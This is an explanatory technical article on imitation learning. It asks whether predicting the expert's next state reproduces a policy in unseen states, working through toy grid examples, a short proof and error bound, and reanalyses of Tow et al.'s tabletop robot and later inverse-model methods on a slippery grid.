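# Outcome prediction and imitation: when a world model is enough to reproduce a policy in unseen states

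## The question and the terms it needs

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system (the learner) acquires a skill from recordings of an expert at work (the demonstrations). Engineers have used it for robot arms, cars, video games and programs that operate a computer. In the simplest form, the learner copies the expert's actions. It can also learn what the world looks like after the expert acts, then choose an action that brings about the same result. Whether this second approach reproduces the expert's behaviour, especially in situations missing from the demonstrations, depends on conditions that a small example can show.

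Suppose a board has three rows and five columns, with one block on it and a camera overhead. In every demonstration, the expert starts with the block at the left end of the top or middle row and pushes it one cell at a time to the right edge. The learner then has to act when the block is in the second column of the bottom row, a position that appears in no demonstration.

A learner that copies actions fits a function from the camera picture to the expert's push. Given the new picture, it outputs a push, which will be "right" if it has learned the pattern. A learner that predicts outcomes fits a function from one picture to the next. Given the new picture, it predicts one with the block one cell further along the bottom row. It then works out where each of the four possible pushes would put the block and also chooses "right", because that push's result is closest to the predicted picture.

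Both learners have to extrapolate to the bottom row, because the demonstrations don't include it. An expert who always pushes right would leave the same demonstrations as one who pushes right in the upper two rows but up in the bottom row. The learner that predicts the picture guesses the outcome instead of the action, but it is still guessing. Tow, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2017) claimed in *What Would You Do?* that, in theory, perfect predictions would lead a robot to imitate a human perfectly across all possible states. Here, that would require the predictions to be perfect in the bottom row too.

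### States, actions and chance

A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, which on the board is the cell the block occupies. An action $a$ is what the expert or the learner does in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of the expert's action from the current state. Training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. A trajectory is the whole sequence $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots$ of one run, and a state trajectory leaves out the actions.

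*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lets a policy depend on the full history of observations and actions, because a single camera image can leave out part of the situation. The current state is enough when it is fully visible and the environment is known, as is the case for the board.

Both the expert and the environment can involve chance. The expert is deterministic if it always makes the same push in the same cell, and stochastic if its push can vary, such as "right" in 80% of cases and "up" in 20% for a given cell. The environment has its own probabilities, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It is deterministic if the state and action fix the next state, and stochastic if they fix only the probabilities of the next states. On a worn board, for example, one push in ten might fail to move the block. If a video shows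 the same cell followed by different cells on different days, a viewer can't tell from this alone whether the variation came from the expert's pushes or the board's response to them.

### Three models of what comes next

An outcome predictor uses only the current state to predict the next state when the expert acts. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and a specified action. An inverse model takes two states and predicts the action that leads from the first to the second.

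| Model | Input | Output | Notation | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictor | current state | next state when the expert acts | $p(s' \mid s)$ | demonstrations, with or without the actions |
| Forward model | current state and a specified action | next state | $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | transitions with their actions, from any source that tried the actions in question |
| Inverse model | current state and a later state | the action taken | $h(a \mid s, s')$ | transitions with their actions, from the expert or from the learner's own trials |

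Much of the practical appeal comes from the difference in the data the two models need. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that recordings with the expert's actions are expensive to collect, while plain video is plentiful. An outcome predictor, which the paper calls a video model, can train on all of the video, and only the inverse model is limited to the small set that includes actions.

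The outcome predictor has the expert's choices built into it. If the expert's policy is $\pi_E$, its target is

$$p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a),$$

an average of what each action does, weighted by how often the expert takes it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, calls this a behaviour mixture. Put in the numbers from above, with an expert who pushes right 80% of the time and up 20%, on the worn board. The block moves right with probability 0.72, moves up with probability 0.18 and stays where it is with probability 0.10. Replace the expert with one of the opposite habits and the 0.72 and the 0.18 change places. The forward model is the same for both experts: a push to the right moves the block right with probability 0.9.

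An outcome predictor therefore cannot replace a forward model. Yu proves that any model without the current action as an input has a minimum average error above zero when predicting what each candidate action would do, wherever the actions differ in their effects. In the middle of a deterministic board, with the four pushes weighted equally, this minimum is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, because the best such a model can do is spread its probability evenly over the four neighbouring cells. More data will not lower this minimum, whereas a perfect forward model has an error of zero.

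A learned forward model also has gaps. If the expert never pushes left, the demonstrations fit both a board where pushing left works normally and one where it does nothing. Yu uses a similar construction to show that observation alone is not generally enough to determine what actions do. The forward model describes the effects of actions rather than the expert's preferences, but its training data may still reflect those preferences.

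An inverse model's predictions can depend on whose behaviour supplied its training data. In the top right corner of a deterministic board, a push up and a push to the right both leave the block where it is. An inverse model trained on an expert who always pushes right will predict "right" for this transition, while one trained on random pushes will assign each of the two actions a probability of one half. Both predictions are correct for their data. By Bayes' rule, an exact inverse model weights each action by how likely it is to produce the transition and by how often the recorded behaviour chose it. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) describes a learner that builds its inverse model from its own experience before it sees any demonstration, so the model reflects how often the learner, not the demonstrator, chose each action. The source of the data makes no difference where every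 action has a distinct effect. Often, however, several actions have the same effect, and then, according to *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026), training steers the learner towards one action for a transition even when several could produce it.

A predict-then-act policy first predicts an outcome and then derives an action from it. It can give the current and predicted states to an inverse model, or it can run candidate actions through a forward model and choose the one whose result is closest to the predicted state, as the learner on the board did. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes these two uses of prediction. A predicted goal is useful only if the controller can reach it, and a comparison of candidate actions is only as good as the model's predictions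 of their effects.

"World model" is a general name for learned models of what happens next, and it hides these differences. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. The paper's definition of a basic predictor includes models with and without actions as input. A simulator has to meet further requirements, including that changing an action should change the predicted future in a stable and sensible way. An outcome predictor can't meet this requirement because it doesn't take actions as input.

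### What it means to reproduce a policy

In the strictest sense, a learner reproduces a policy if it takes the same action as the expert in each state, or gives each action the same probability. In a looser sense, it only has to produce the same distribution of state trajectories, so that from the same start the block travels the same routes with the same frequencies. In an even looser sense, it only has to match the expert's success rate, which is how often the block reaches its goal.

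If the state contains everything the expert acts on, agreement in actions brings the rest with it. The probability of a trajectory is

$$p(s_1) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and when the learner works in the expert's environment from the expert's starting states, only the factor $\pi$ can differ. Equal action probabilities therefore give equal trajectories, and equal trajectories give equal success. The implications do not run backwards.

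Two policies that differ only in whether they push up or right in the top right corner produce identical state trajectories on the deterministic board. The difference between matching actions and matching states is larger when the demonstrator and learner have different bodies. Tow and colleagues treat the human's and the robot's possible actions as two different sets, so "the same action" has no meaning and only states can be compared. The outcome predictor is the natural object for that comparison, because summing the actions out of the formula above leaves $p(s_1) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$. A correct outcome predictor and the starting state therefore determine the whole distribution of state trajectories, though the learner may still have no action that produces the predicted state.

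Success is compatible with very different trajectories. From the bottom left corner of the board to the top right there are 15 shortest routes. An expert who goes along the bottom row and then up, and a learner who goes up and then along the top row, both arrive every time, and their routes share only the first cell and the last. Yu regards equality on one score as too weak a test for this reason, and compares policies on every possible score $U$ between 0 and 1 that one could give a trajectory. Writing $J_U(\pi)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$, he shows that

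$$\sup_U \left| J_U(\pi) - J_U(\pi') \right| = \mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi'}).$$

The term on the right is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two trajectory distributions assign to any one event. It is 1, the maximum, for the two routes, although their success rates are equal. A score that penalised crossing the top row would differ between the two routes.

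Conversely, as Yu points out, a learner can have the right probabilities for everything it observes and still fail to reproduce the expert's trajectories if the expert acted on information the learner lacks. Suppose a wall with two gaps crosses the board, and in each run a pane of glass, invisible to the camera, closes one gap at random. The expert sees the glass and always takes the open gap, so it uses each gap half of the time. A learner that matches these frequencies exactly will choose each gap with probability one half and hit the glass in about half of its runs.

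Real learners match the expert only in part, and matching it more closely does not always improve their results. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained behaviour-cloning policies for Klask, a table-top game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The expert was a trained policy playing in simulation. As the demonstrations grew from 80,000 time steps to 5 million, the share of the variation in the expert's commands that the clones predicted on held-out recordings rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but their results stayed flat, at about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's. The gap is small, and 0.67 is still far from full agreement, so the experiment does not show how well a near-perfect copy would play.

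### New samples and unseen states

The Klask figures for predicted commands come from fresh recordings of the same expert, so the test covers only familiar situations. Similarly, a new photograph of the block in the middle row, third column of the board matches no earlier picture exactly, but the demonstrations include that cell. An unseen state is one that does not occur in the demonstrations, such as the block in any cell of the bottom row. Tow and colleagues use "unseen" in this sense, since the lighting, camera and object stay the same and only the object's position is new.

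A state can be missing from the demonstrations because the expert rarely visits it or because the expert never does, and more recordings help only in the first case. Morin and colleagues define a state visitation distribution, the probability of finding a policy in a given state at a randomly chosen time step. A rarely visited state has a small positive probability, so a large enough set of recordings will include it, but no number of recordings will include a state whose probability is zero. Yu's exact results on learned policies hold for "almost every" history under the demonstration distribution, which excludes histories with probability zero. A model could fit the expert's behaviour in the upper two rows without error and give any answer at all in the bottom row.

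Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states that the learner's own actions lead to. One wrong push can move the block to a cell it never occupies in the demonstrations, and the learner must then choose its next push from there.

Sohm and colleagues observed this in a clone trained on 80,000 time steps of human play. The clone had learned to track the ball and react when the ball changed direction. But once a collision knocked its peg into a part of the board where the human players' pegs had not been, the clone could not recover, and the peg drifted to the wall.

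## A tabletop robot that acts by predicting the next image

Tow and colleagues made their claim about perfect predictions when they presented a method called Learning from Prediction. They wanted a robot to learn a task by watching a person do it. Existing methods also needed a mapping from the person's body to the robot's, a reward signal, or a record of the person's actions. Tow and colleagues assumed that the robot cannot know why the person chose a move or which moves the person could have made. It has only camera pictures of the table before and after each move.

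The table was a grid of 15 columns and 9 rows, with one round, black object on it and a colour camera overhead. In one task, *movetopos*, the person moved the object right along its row to the last column and then up to the top right corner. In the other, *pushpull*, the person moved the object right if it lay in the upper half of the grid and left if it lay in the lower half. The person moved it one cell at a time, and the camera took a picture after each move. A two-armed Baxter robot then had to do the same tasks from every starting cell.

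### Five predictions and one comparison

For all its predictions the team used PredNet, an existing neural network that predicts the next frame of a video. For each task, one PredNet learned from the pictures of the person at work and served as the outcome predictor. Given a picture $s$ of the table, it outputs a picture $\hat E(s)$ of the table after the person's next move. Four more PredNets, one for each of the robot's moves (up, down, left and right), made up the forward model. Each outputs a picture $\hat F(s,a)$ of the table after the robot has made move $a$. At every step the robot photographs the table, computes the five predictions and makes the move

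$$\pi(s) = \arg\min_a \; d\big(\hat E(s), \hat F(s,a)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how much two pictures differ. The paper uses the mean squared error, which is the squared difference in value at each pixel, averaged over the picture.

The forward model needed little training data, because the robot only had to make each move in two passes across the grid. The team photographed the object in each cell without the robot's arm, because otherwise the predictions would have included a particular arm posture as well as the object's position. The person's arm was still visible in the demonstrations.

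### A proof for a table without chance

The paper states its claim without a proof, but one takes only a few lines if neither the person nor the table involves chance. The person then makes the same move whenever the table looks the same, so a single state $E(s)$ follows when the person acts in state $s$. Likewise, a single state $F(s,a)$ follows when the robot makes move $a$. The proof needs four premises:

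- The outcome predictor is right in every state: $\hat E(s) = E(s)$.
- The forward model is right for every state and every move: $\hat F(s,a) = F(s,a)$.
- The robot can always produce the person's result: in every state there is a move $a^*$ with $F(s,a^*) = E(s)$.
- The distance separates outcomes: $d(x,y)$ is zero if $x$ and $y$ are the same state and positive if they are not.

In any state $s$, the distance between the two predictions for the move $a^*$ is $d(E(s), E(s)) = 0$. No distance is smaller than zero, so the move that the robot picks must also have a distance of zero. Its result is therefore $E(s)$, so the robot leaves the table exactly as the person would have. The same argument applies to every later state, so the robot and the person produce the same state trajectory from any start.

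More than one move may have a distance of zero. For example, when the block is in the top right corner of the small board, two of the pushes leave it where it is. The robot may pick either, which does no harm if only the state matters.

Each premise can fail. If the same move can have different results, $E(s)$ and $F(s,a)$ are no longer single states, and the argument does not apply. Tow and colleagues allow for chance in their description of the table, but their predictors output only the most probable next picture.

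The robot may also be unable to produce the person's result. It then has to choose the closest picture it can produce, and comparing pixels is a poor way to find it. Suppose the person slides the object two cells to the right at a time, while the robot can move it only one cell. If pictures of the object in different cells don't overlap, all four of the robot's moves give pictures that differ from the prediction by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't favour "right". Measuring distance on the grid would favour it, because a push to the right leaves the object one cell from the predicted position, while a push to the left leaves it three cells away.

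### How much error the choice can absorb

The robot can choose correctly with imperfect predictions. Suppose the distance $d$ obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one picture to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Suppose also that any two different results of the robot's moves in state $s$ lie at least $g$ apart. Let $\varepsilon_E$ be the error of the outcome predictor in that state, $d(\hat E(s), E(s))$, and let $\varepsilon_F$ be the largest error of the forward model for any of the moves. For the move $a^*$ that reproduces the person's result,

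$$d\big(\hat E(s), \hat F(s,a^*)\big) \le \varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_F.$$

For any move $a$ with a different result,

$$d\big(\hat E(s), \hat F(s,a)\big) \ge d\big(E(s), F(s,a)\big) - \varepsilon_E - \varepsilon_F \ge g - (\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_F).$$

The robot is certain to choose correctly if the upper limit in the first line is below the lower limit in the second, that is, if

$$\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_F < \frac{g}{2}.$$

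The Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, ranks the moves in the same order as the mean squared error but, unlike the mean squared error, obeys the triangle inequality. The result therefore also applies to the robot's rule, with the errors measured as Euclidean distances.

Suppose each cell on the small board of three rows and five columns takes up 10 by 10 pixels in the picture. The table is white (pixel value 1), and the block is black (pixel value 0) and fills its cell. Two pictures with the block in different cells differ by 1 in each of 200 pixels, so $g = \sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, and the choice is safe if the two errors add up to less than about 7.1. This limit does not depend on the number of cells, so it would be the same on a grid of 15 by 9 cells.

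Now suppose that the forward model is perfect, that the person would push right, and that the outcome predictor splits its prediction between "right" and "up". It outputs a blurred picture, with a block at 70% darkness in the cell to the right and another at 30% in the cell above. This picture is 4.2 away from the true result and 9.9 away from the result of a push up, so the robot pushes right. If the shares are instead 40% and 60%, the error is 8.5, and the robot pushes up. The choice changes where the shares are equal and the error is $g/2$, so no higher limit on the error could guarantee the right choice.

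An error above the limit may still be harmless. Suppose the predicted picture is correct except that it also shows the person's arm, as a black strip across two cells that the block cannot reach in one move. The error is then 14.1, twice the limit. But the arm adds the same 200 to the squared distance for each of the four moves, so their order does not change. This would explain why the team could leave the person's arm in the demonstrations.

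On a grid, prediction errors below the limit also don't carry over to the next step, because the robot still puts the object in exactly the cell where the person would have put it. But a single cell where the robot chooses wrongly can ruin every run that passes through it.

### Good choices and failed runs

Tow and colleagues started the robot from every cell except the goals. They report 135 starts for *movetopos* in the text, but the grid has 135 cells including the goal. The reported percentages fit 134 starts, the number in one of the captions. The 112 starts for *pushpull* are consistent with eight rows of 14 cells, without the middle row.

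When the outcome predictor received only the current picture, the robot reached the goal from 10.4% of the starting cells in *movetopos* and 37.5% in *pushpull*, although it chose the correct move in 94.0% and 71.4% of cells. When the predictor also received the pictures from earlier steps of the run, the robot reached the goal from 100% and 74.1% of the starting cells. The table lists the counts behind these percentages and, for comparison, what a robot would achieve if it pushed right in every cell.

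| | *movetopos* | *pushpull* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cells | 134 | 112 |
| Right choice from a single picture | 126 (94.0%) | 80 (71.4%) |
| Goal reached, single picture | 14 (10.4%) | 42 (37.5%) |
| Goal reached, with earlier pictures | 134 (100%) | 83 (74.1%) |
| Right choice if the robot always pushed right | 126 (94.0%) | 56 (50.0%) |
| Goal reached if the robot always pushed right | 14 (10.4%) | 56 (50.0%) |

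A run in *movetopos* takes up to 22 moves, any of which can go wrong, but this accounts for only part of the failures. If each move had independently had a 6% chance of going wrong, about 53% of the runs would still have succeeded.

The location of the errors probably explains the rest. In *movetopos* the correct move is "right" in 126 cells and "up" in the 8 cells of the last column below the goal. A robot that always pushed right would choose correctly in 94.0% of cells and reach the goal only from the 14 other cells of the top row, or 10.4% of the starts. Both figures match the robot's results from single pictures. The paper does not list the wrong cells, but it reports poor predictions where the path turns from right to up, with very similar errors for "right" and "up". Every run from the lower eight rows has to make this turn, and it seems the robot never made it when given a single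 picture.

In *pushpull* the robot made more wrong choices but succeeded more often. It chose correctly 71.4% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have succeeded in about 18% of runs, half the actual figure. This suggests that the errors were clustered and ruined fewer runs than independent errors would have. Many were in the lower half of the grid, where the robot first pushed right instead of left from at least 26 of the 56 starting cells.

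### What the earlier pictures added

In both tasks, the correct move depends only on which cell the object is in, so the earlier pictures add no information about the task beyond what the current one shows. The earlier pictures compensated for a weakness in the predictor, since networks like PredNet are designed to predict the next frame from a sequence, and the team had to train the predictor to work from a single picture.

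In *movetopos*, 50 of the 134 successful runs took one extra step at the turn. A detour on a grid adds an even number of steps, so the object must have stayed in place once, presumably because the robot pushed it against the right edge. A robot that uses only the current picture would then get the same picture again and repeat the push indefinitely. This predictor also takes the earlier pictures as input, so its input was longer after the failed push, and the robot's next move was up.

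In *pushpull* the object never changes direction during a run, so a predictor that continued the last movement would be right at every step except the first, where there is no movement to continue. The results fit this description. With earlier pictures, all 80 runs that began with a right choice reached the goal, but only 3 of the 32 that began with a wrong one did. Without earlier pictures, at least 38 of those 80 starts led to failure. The paper shows one such starting cell, the third from the right in the bottom row. The robot pushed the object right, away from the goal, when a run started there, but kept pushing it left when it arrived there from the right edge.

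The outcome predictor had learned from sequences in which a person moved the object by one cell between pictures. A robot that moved it by half a cell, or diagonally, would have produced sequences unlike any in the training data. The team therefore restricted the robot to four moves, each covering the same distance as the person's. This gave up part of the original aim of letting a person demonstrate a task without regard to what the robot could do.

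Tow and colleagues expect that better predictions from single pictures would let the person and the robot move objects differently. This would remove the need for similar sequences, but the robot would still need to be able to produce the person's result in one move. If it could not, as in the two-cell slide, comparing pixels might not even lead it to choose a move in the right direction.

### The generalisation is in the premises

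The proof assumes that the outcome predictor is right even in cells where the person never moved the object, which is what needs explaining. Behaviour cloning has the same guarantee under a similar assumption, since a learner that correctly predicts the person's action in every state, and can carry it out, will imitate the person perfectly. If every move has a different result, a learner with a perfect forward model can work out the move from the result and the result from the move, so the two assumptions are equivalent. The proof therefore doesn't show that predicting outcomes works better than copying actions in unseen states.

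It does justify the step from watching to acting. The robot only has to infer from the demonstrations how the person would change the table. It can learn the effects of its own moves from its own trials, which can include cells missing from the demonstrations. This helps when the person and the robot have different bodies.

The 2017 experiment had no behaviour-cloning baseline, so it did not test whether predicting pictures generalises better than predicting moves. The robot had no record of the person's actions, but the team could have inferred them, because the person and the robot shared the same four moves and any two successive pictures showed which move the person had made. The team could then have labelled the pictures with these moves and trained a network to predict the label from the current picture.

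A rule of always pushing right does as well as the robot with single pictures in *movetopos* and better in *pushpull*, where it reaches the goal in 50% of runs against the robot's 37.5%. The robot with earlier pictures clearly beats the rule in both tasks, so its network had learned something about them. Its predictor used the history of the run, whereas the paper's formula for the robot's choice uses only the current state.

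The unseen states in the test were only other cells of the same table, and the reported success rates combine these cells with the ones from the demonstrations. In *movetopos*, the robot succeeded 100% of the time, so it succeeded from every unseen cell too. In *pushpull*, it succeeded 74.1% of the time overall, but the rate could have been lower in the rows that the person never used. The authors call the work a proof of concept and leave three-dimensional tasks, varied backgrounds and distracting objects to future work.

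The lead author, Adam Tow, left his doctorate in 2017 to join a start-up, Dorabot, according to the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's profile *Adam Tow*. His 2018 papers, listed in dblp's online bibliography *Adam W. Tow*, include one on dividing images into labelled regions.

### A later robot with a behaviour-cloning baseline

Wu, Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2019), in *Model-based Behavioral Cloning with Future Image Similarity Learning*, tested a similar rule without drawing on the 2017 paper, and they did compare it with behaviour cloning. A person steered a small wheeled robot through a room towards one of seven objects, and the team used 224 of these runs for training. They used the recorded steering commands and camera pictures to train a forward model of the pictures.

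In place of a separate outcome predictor, a second network, the critic, learned to estimate how much a predicted picture differed from the one that followed the expert's action. To train it, the team had the forward model predict the results of many random commands from a recorded picture, then compared each prediction with the next picture in the recording. In use, the robot considered 60 possible turns of up to 30 degrees either way and made the one whose predicted picture the critic rated closest to what would follow the expert's action.

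The team ran 54 trials of each method in the real room, varying the positions of the robot and the target. Behaviour cloning reached the target in 37% of trials, and the best version of the new method reached it in 94%. For ten placements, the team also compared the robot's path with an expert's, using a score that is lower for more similar paths. Behaviour cloning scored 28.26 and the new method 5.98, so the new method also followed the expert's route more closely.

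The gap was smaller in a simulated task with an obstacle between the robot and the target, where behaviour cloning succeeded in 44% of trials and the new method in 63%, again over 54 trials each. Both figures for the new method come from a forward model with an extra random input, which produced sharper pictures. Without this input, the method reached 41% in the simulation, slightly below behaviour cloning, and at most 74% in the real room. Predicting pictures therefore gave no advantage by itself, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the random input. One possible reason, based on the tolerance argument, is that blurred predictions leave a smaller margin between the right action and the wrong ones.

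Both methods learned from the same recordings, so a difference in data can't explain the results. But the clone learned only from the expert's own commands and output a single command, while the critic also learned from the predicted results of many other commands, and the robot then chose a command from a list. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of comparing pictures. It also used recordings of the expert's actions, which Tow and colleagues had aimed to do without.

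## A slippery grid where the outcome does not reveal the action

The proof for Tow and colleagues' robot requires each move to have a single result. A small example shows how much of their claim still holds when results vary. A block starts in the middle of a row of seven cells, with a pit at the left end and a goal at the right end. The action "right" moves the block one cell right with probability 0.8 and one cell left with probability 0.2. The action "left" swaps these probabilities. A run ends when the block reaches the pit or the goal. The expert always chooses "right", but the block still ends up in the pit in 1.5% of runs.

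The demonstrations show only the block's positions. The block moves left in one step out of five, and each of these moves could be a choice or a slip. Suppose the learner has unlimited data, so it knows both the outcome probabilities $p(s' \mid s)$ and the effects of its actions $P(s' \mid s, a)$ exactly. Any failure then comes from how it uses its predictions.

### A single predicted position

A predictor trained on squared error learns the average outcome, which can be a state the expert never reaches. If a different expert chooses "left" and "right" equally often, the block moves one cell either way with equal probability. The average displacement is then zero, so the predictor expects the block to stay in its current cell. A forward model trained in the same way predicts a displacement of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ cells for "right" and $-0.6$ for "left". Both are equally far from zero, so the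 learner can't choose between them by comparing predictions. If the learner also had an action "wait" that kept the block in place, "wait" would match the prediction exactly and the block would never move.

Predicting the most probable position avoids the empty middle but loses the expert's mixture of actions. An expert who chooses "right" in 70% of steps moves the block right in $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of them. The most probable outcome is always a move to the right, so the learner always chooses "right".

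Single predictions do work for the expert who always chooses "right", because the average displacement of 0.6 matches the forward model's prediction for that action. More generally, averages are enough if the expert is deterministic and no two actions have the same average result.

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* presents a recent method that alternates between training a policy and a forward model. The policy learns to choose actions whose predicted results are close to the expert's next states. According to the paper's convergence argument, a forward model trained on squared error approaches the average next state. With the expert who goes either way, "wait" would have an expected squared error of 1 and each push 1.36, so this method would also learn to wait.

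The method nevertheless did well in five simulated control tasks. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the teacher, it averaged 1.02 over 10,000 starting states not seen in training, while an older method based on an inverse model averaged 0.59. But the paper assumes that a state and an action determine the next state, so these results do not show how the method handles slips.

### When a slip looks like a choice

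Now let the learner use the whole distribution. It draws one outcome from $p(s' \mid s)$ and chooses the action most likely to produce it. With the original expert, it draws a move to the right 80% of the time and chooses "right", and the rest of the time it draws a move to the left and chooses "left". The block therefore moves right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

compared with 0.8 for the expert. The learner has counted chance twice. The outcome it draws may already include a slip, which it treats as a choice, and its own action can then slip as well.

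An inverse model could replace the rule of choosing the most likely action. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the policy that collected the inverse model's training data. By Bayes' rule, the exact inverse model is

$$h_\beta(a \mid s, s') = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b \beta(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b)}.$$

If the data come from random actions, both values of $\beta$ are 0.5. The model then gives "right" a probability of 0.8 after a move to the right and 0.2 after a move to the left. In the expert's recordings, 80% of these moves are to the right and 20% are to the left, so the average probability of "right" is again $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This time 0.68 is the probability of choosing "right", and the block moves right less often than that.

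If the data come from the expert, $\beta$ is 1 for "right" and 0 for "left". After a move to the left, the formula gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.2 + 0 \times 0.8} = 1,$$

and it also gives 1 after a move to the right. The model correctly attributes every move to the left to a slip. An inverse model trained on the expert's own recorded actions recovers the policy of any expert in this way, because the denominator is then the outcome predictor itself and cancels in the average.

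| Learner | Chooses "right" | Block moves right | Runs lost to the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 100% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Draws an outcome, takes the action most likely to produce it | 80% | 68% | 9.4% |
| Draws an outcome, then an action from an inverse model trained on random actions | 68% | 60.8% | 21.1% |
| The same, with an inverse model trained on the expert's actions | 100% | 80% | 1.5% |

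### Whose data the inverse model learned from

*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses the same form for the inverse model. When only one action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, the denominator has a single term and $\beta$ cancels as long as it isn't zero, so the inverse model doesn't depend on the source of the data.

Randomness alone doesn't cause the problem. If "right" moved the block one or two cells to the right at random, and "left" did the same to the left, the results would vary, but each could come from only one action. Morin and colleagues note that in such cases the inverse model is deterministic however random the expert is.

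Robotics researchers still train inverse models on data that did not come from the expert. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) trains both an inverse and a forward model on recordings of a robot following random paths through its workspace. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) describes the same step with an arbitrary controller that follows given paths. Training on such data does no harm if two successive poses of the arm reveal the command between them, but it would bias the labels on a slippery row.

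*Value from Observations* (2025) gives its learner expert recordings without actions and background recordings with actions. The paper notes that the quality and distribution of the background recordings strongly affect what the learner can achieve. These recordings can also be hard to collect. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, warns that an inverse model needs many exploratory trials, which can be dangerous on real equipment.

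One alternative in the survey is to learn a policy over a small set of unnamed "latent" actions that describe the expert's transitions. On the slippery row, two latent actions could easily come to mean "moved right" and "moved left". The latent policy would then choose "moved left" in 20% of steps, which again counts slips as choices.

### Retraining on the learner's own behaviour

The learner can improve a biased inverse model without seeing the expert's actions. It begins with random actions, uses the inverse model to label the expert's transitions and clones the labels. It then acts with the new policy, trains a new inverse model on the results and labels the same demonstrations again. Let $q$ be the learner's current probability of choosing "right". If each transition keeps the full probabilities from the inverse model as its label, the next value is

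$$q' = 0.8 \cdot \frac{0.8q}{0.8q + 0.2(1-q)} + 0.2 \cdot \frac{0.2q}{0.2q + 0.8(1-q)}.$$

Starting from 0.50, this gives 0.68, 0.79 and 0.84. As the learner chooses "right" more often, its own data contain more leftward moves that followed "right", so the inverse model attributes more of the expert's leftward moves to slips.

This procedure is expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data is missing, in this case the expert's actions. The expectation step calculates how probable each action is for each transition under the current policy. The maximisation step sets the new policy to the average of these probabilities. No round can make the demonstrations less probable under the learner's policy. Their log-probability is a concave function of the action probabilities, so the procedure cannot get stuck below the maximum as long as every action starts with a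 positive probability.

Convergence can be slow. Here $q$ is 0.95 after ten rounds and about 0.995 after a hundred, because all policies close to "always right" make the demonstrations almost equally probable. If an action's probability reaches zero, it stays at zero. A learner that always chooses "left" collects no transitions caused by "right", so its inverse model never assigns a transition to "right".

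*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* introduced a loop of this kind in 2018. Its first version used only random trials, from 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart to 500,000 for a simulated four-legged body. Two rival methods that had access to the expert's actions needed at least 40 times as many trials to do as well. Without retraining, the method did worse than the others at driving a car up a hill. Performance improved as the learner took more steps to retrain after seeing the demonstrations.

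Unlike expectation-maximisation, the 2018 method labels each transition with its single most probable action and discards the probabilities. On the slippery row, the first round then labels 80% of the transitions "right". In the second round, the inverse model gives both actions a probability of exactly one half after a move to the left, so the next label depends on how the program breaks ties.

For the expert who chooses "right" in 70% of steps, the first round labels 62% of the transitions "right", and every later round produces the same labels. If the loop used full probabilities, it would approach the correct 70%.

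Yang and colleagues objected that the 2018 method has no theoretical guarantee, because an ideal inverse model requires the ideal policy. Expectation-maximisation overcomes this problem in the row, where the learner visits every cell and has unlimited data. In a larger environment, a poor policy may never reach the states in the demonstrations, leaving the inverse model without data for those states.

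Robertson and Walter (2020) analysed this difficulty in *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation*. Their version starts with a policy learned from a few demonstrations that include actions, then alternates between acting, retraining and relabelling. They assume that the inverse model is learnable, that there are many more demonstrations without actions than with them, and that the experts sometimes make random mistakes, so the demonstrations show how to recover.

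Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of steps in which the first policy chooses wrongly, and let $u$ measure how much damage one mistake does. In the analysis, at least $1 - u\varepsilon$ of the learner's trials are useful. If $u = 20$ and 4% of choices are wrong, at least a fifth of the trials are useful. A single round of retraining needs a number of trials proportional to $1/(1 - u\varepsilon)$, while continual retraining makes this growth logarithmic. The guarantee does not cover a first policy with $u\varepsilon \geq 1$.

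In their experiments with a car on a hill and two simulated walking bodies, the learner approached or matched the expert, but it improved less when the expert made no random mistakes. The analysis also assumes that actions can be inferred from transitions, which is not true in the slippery row. It therefore explains how retraining brings the learner to the right states, while expectation-maximisation explains how retraining resolves ambiguous outcomes once the learner is there.

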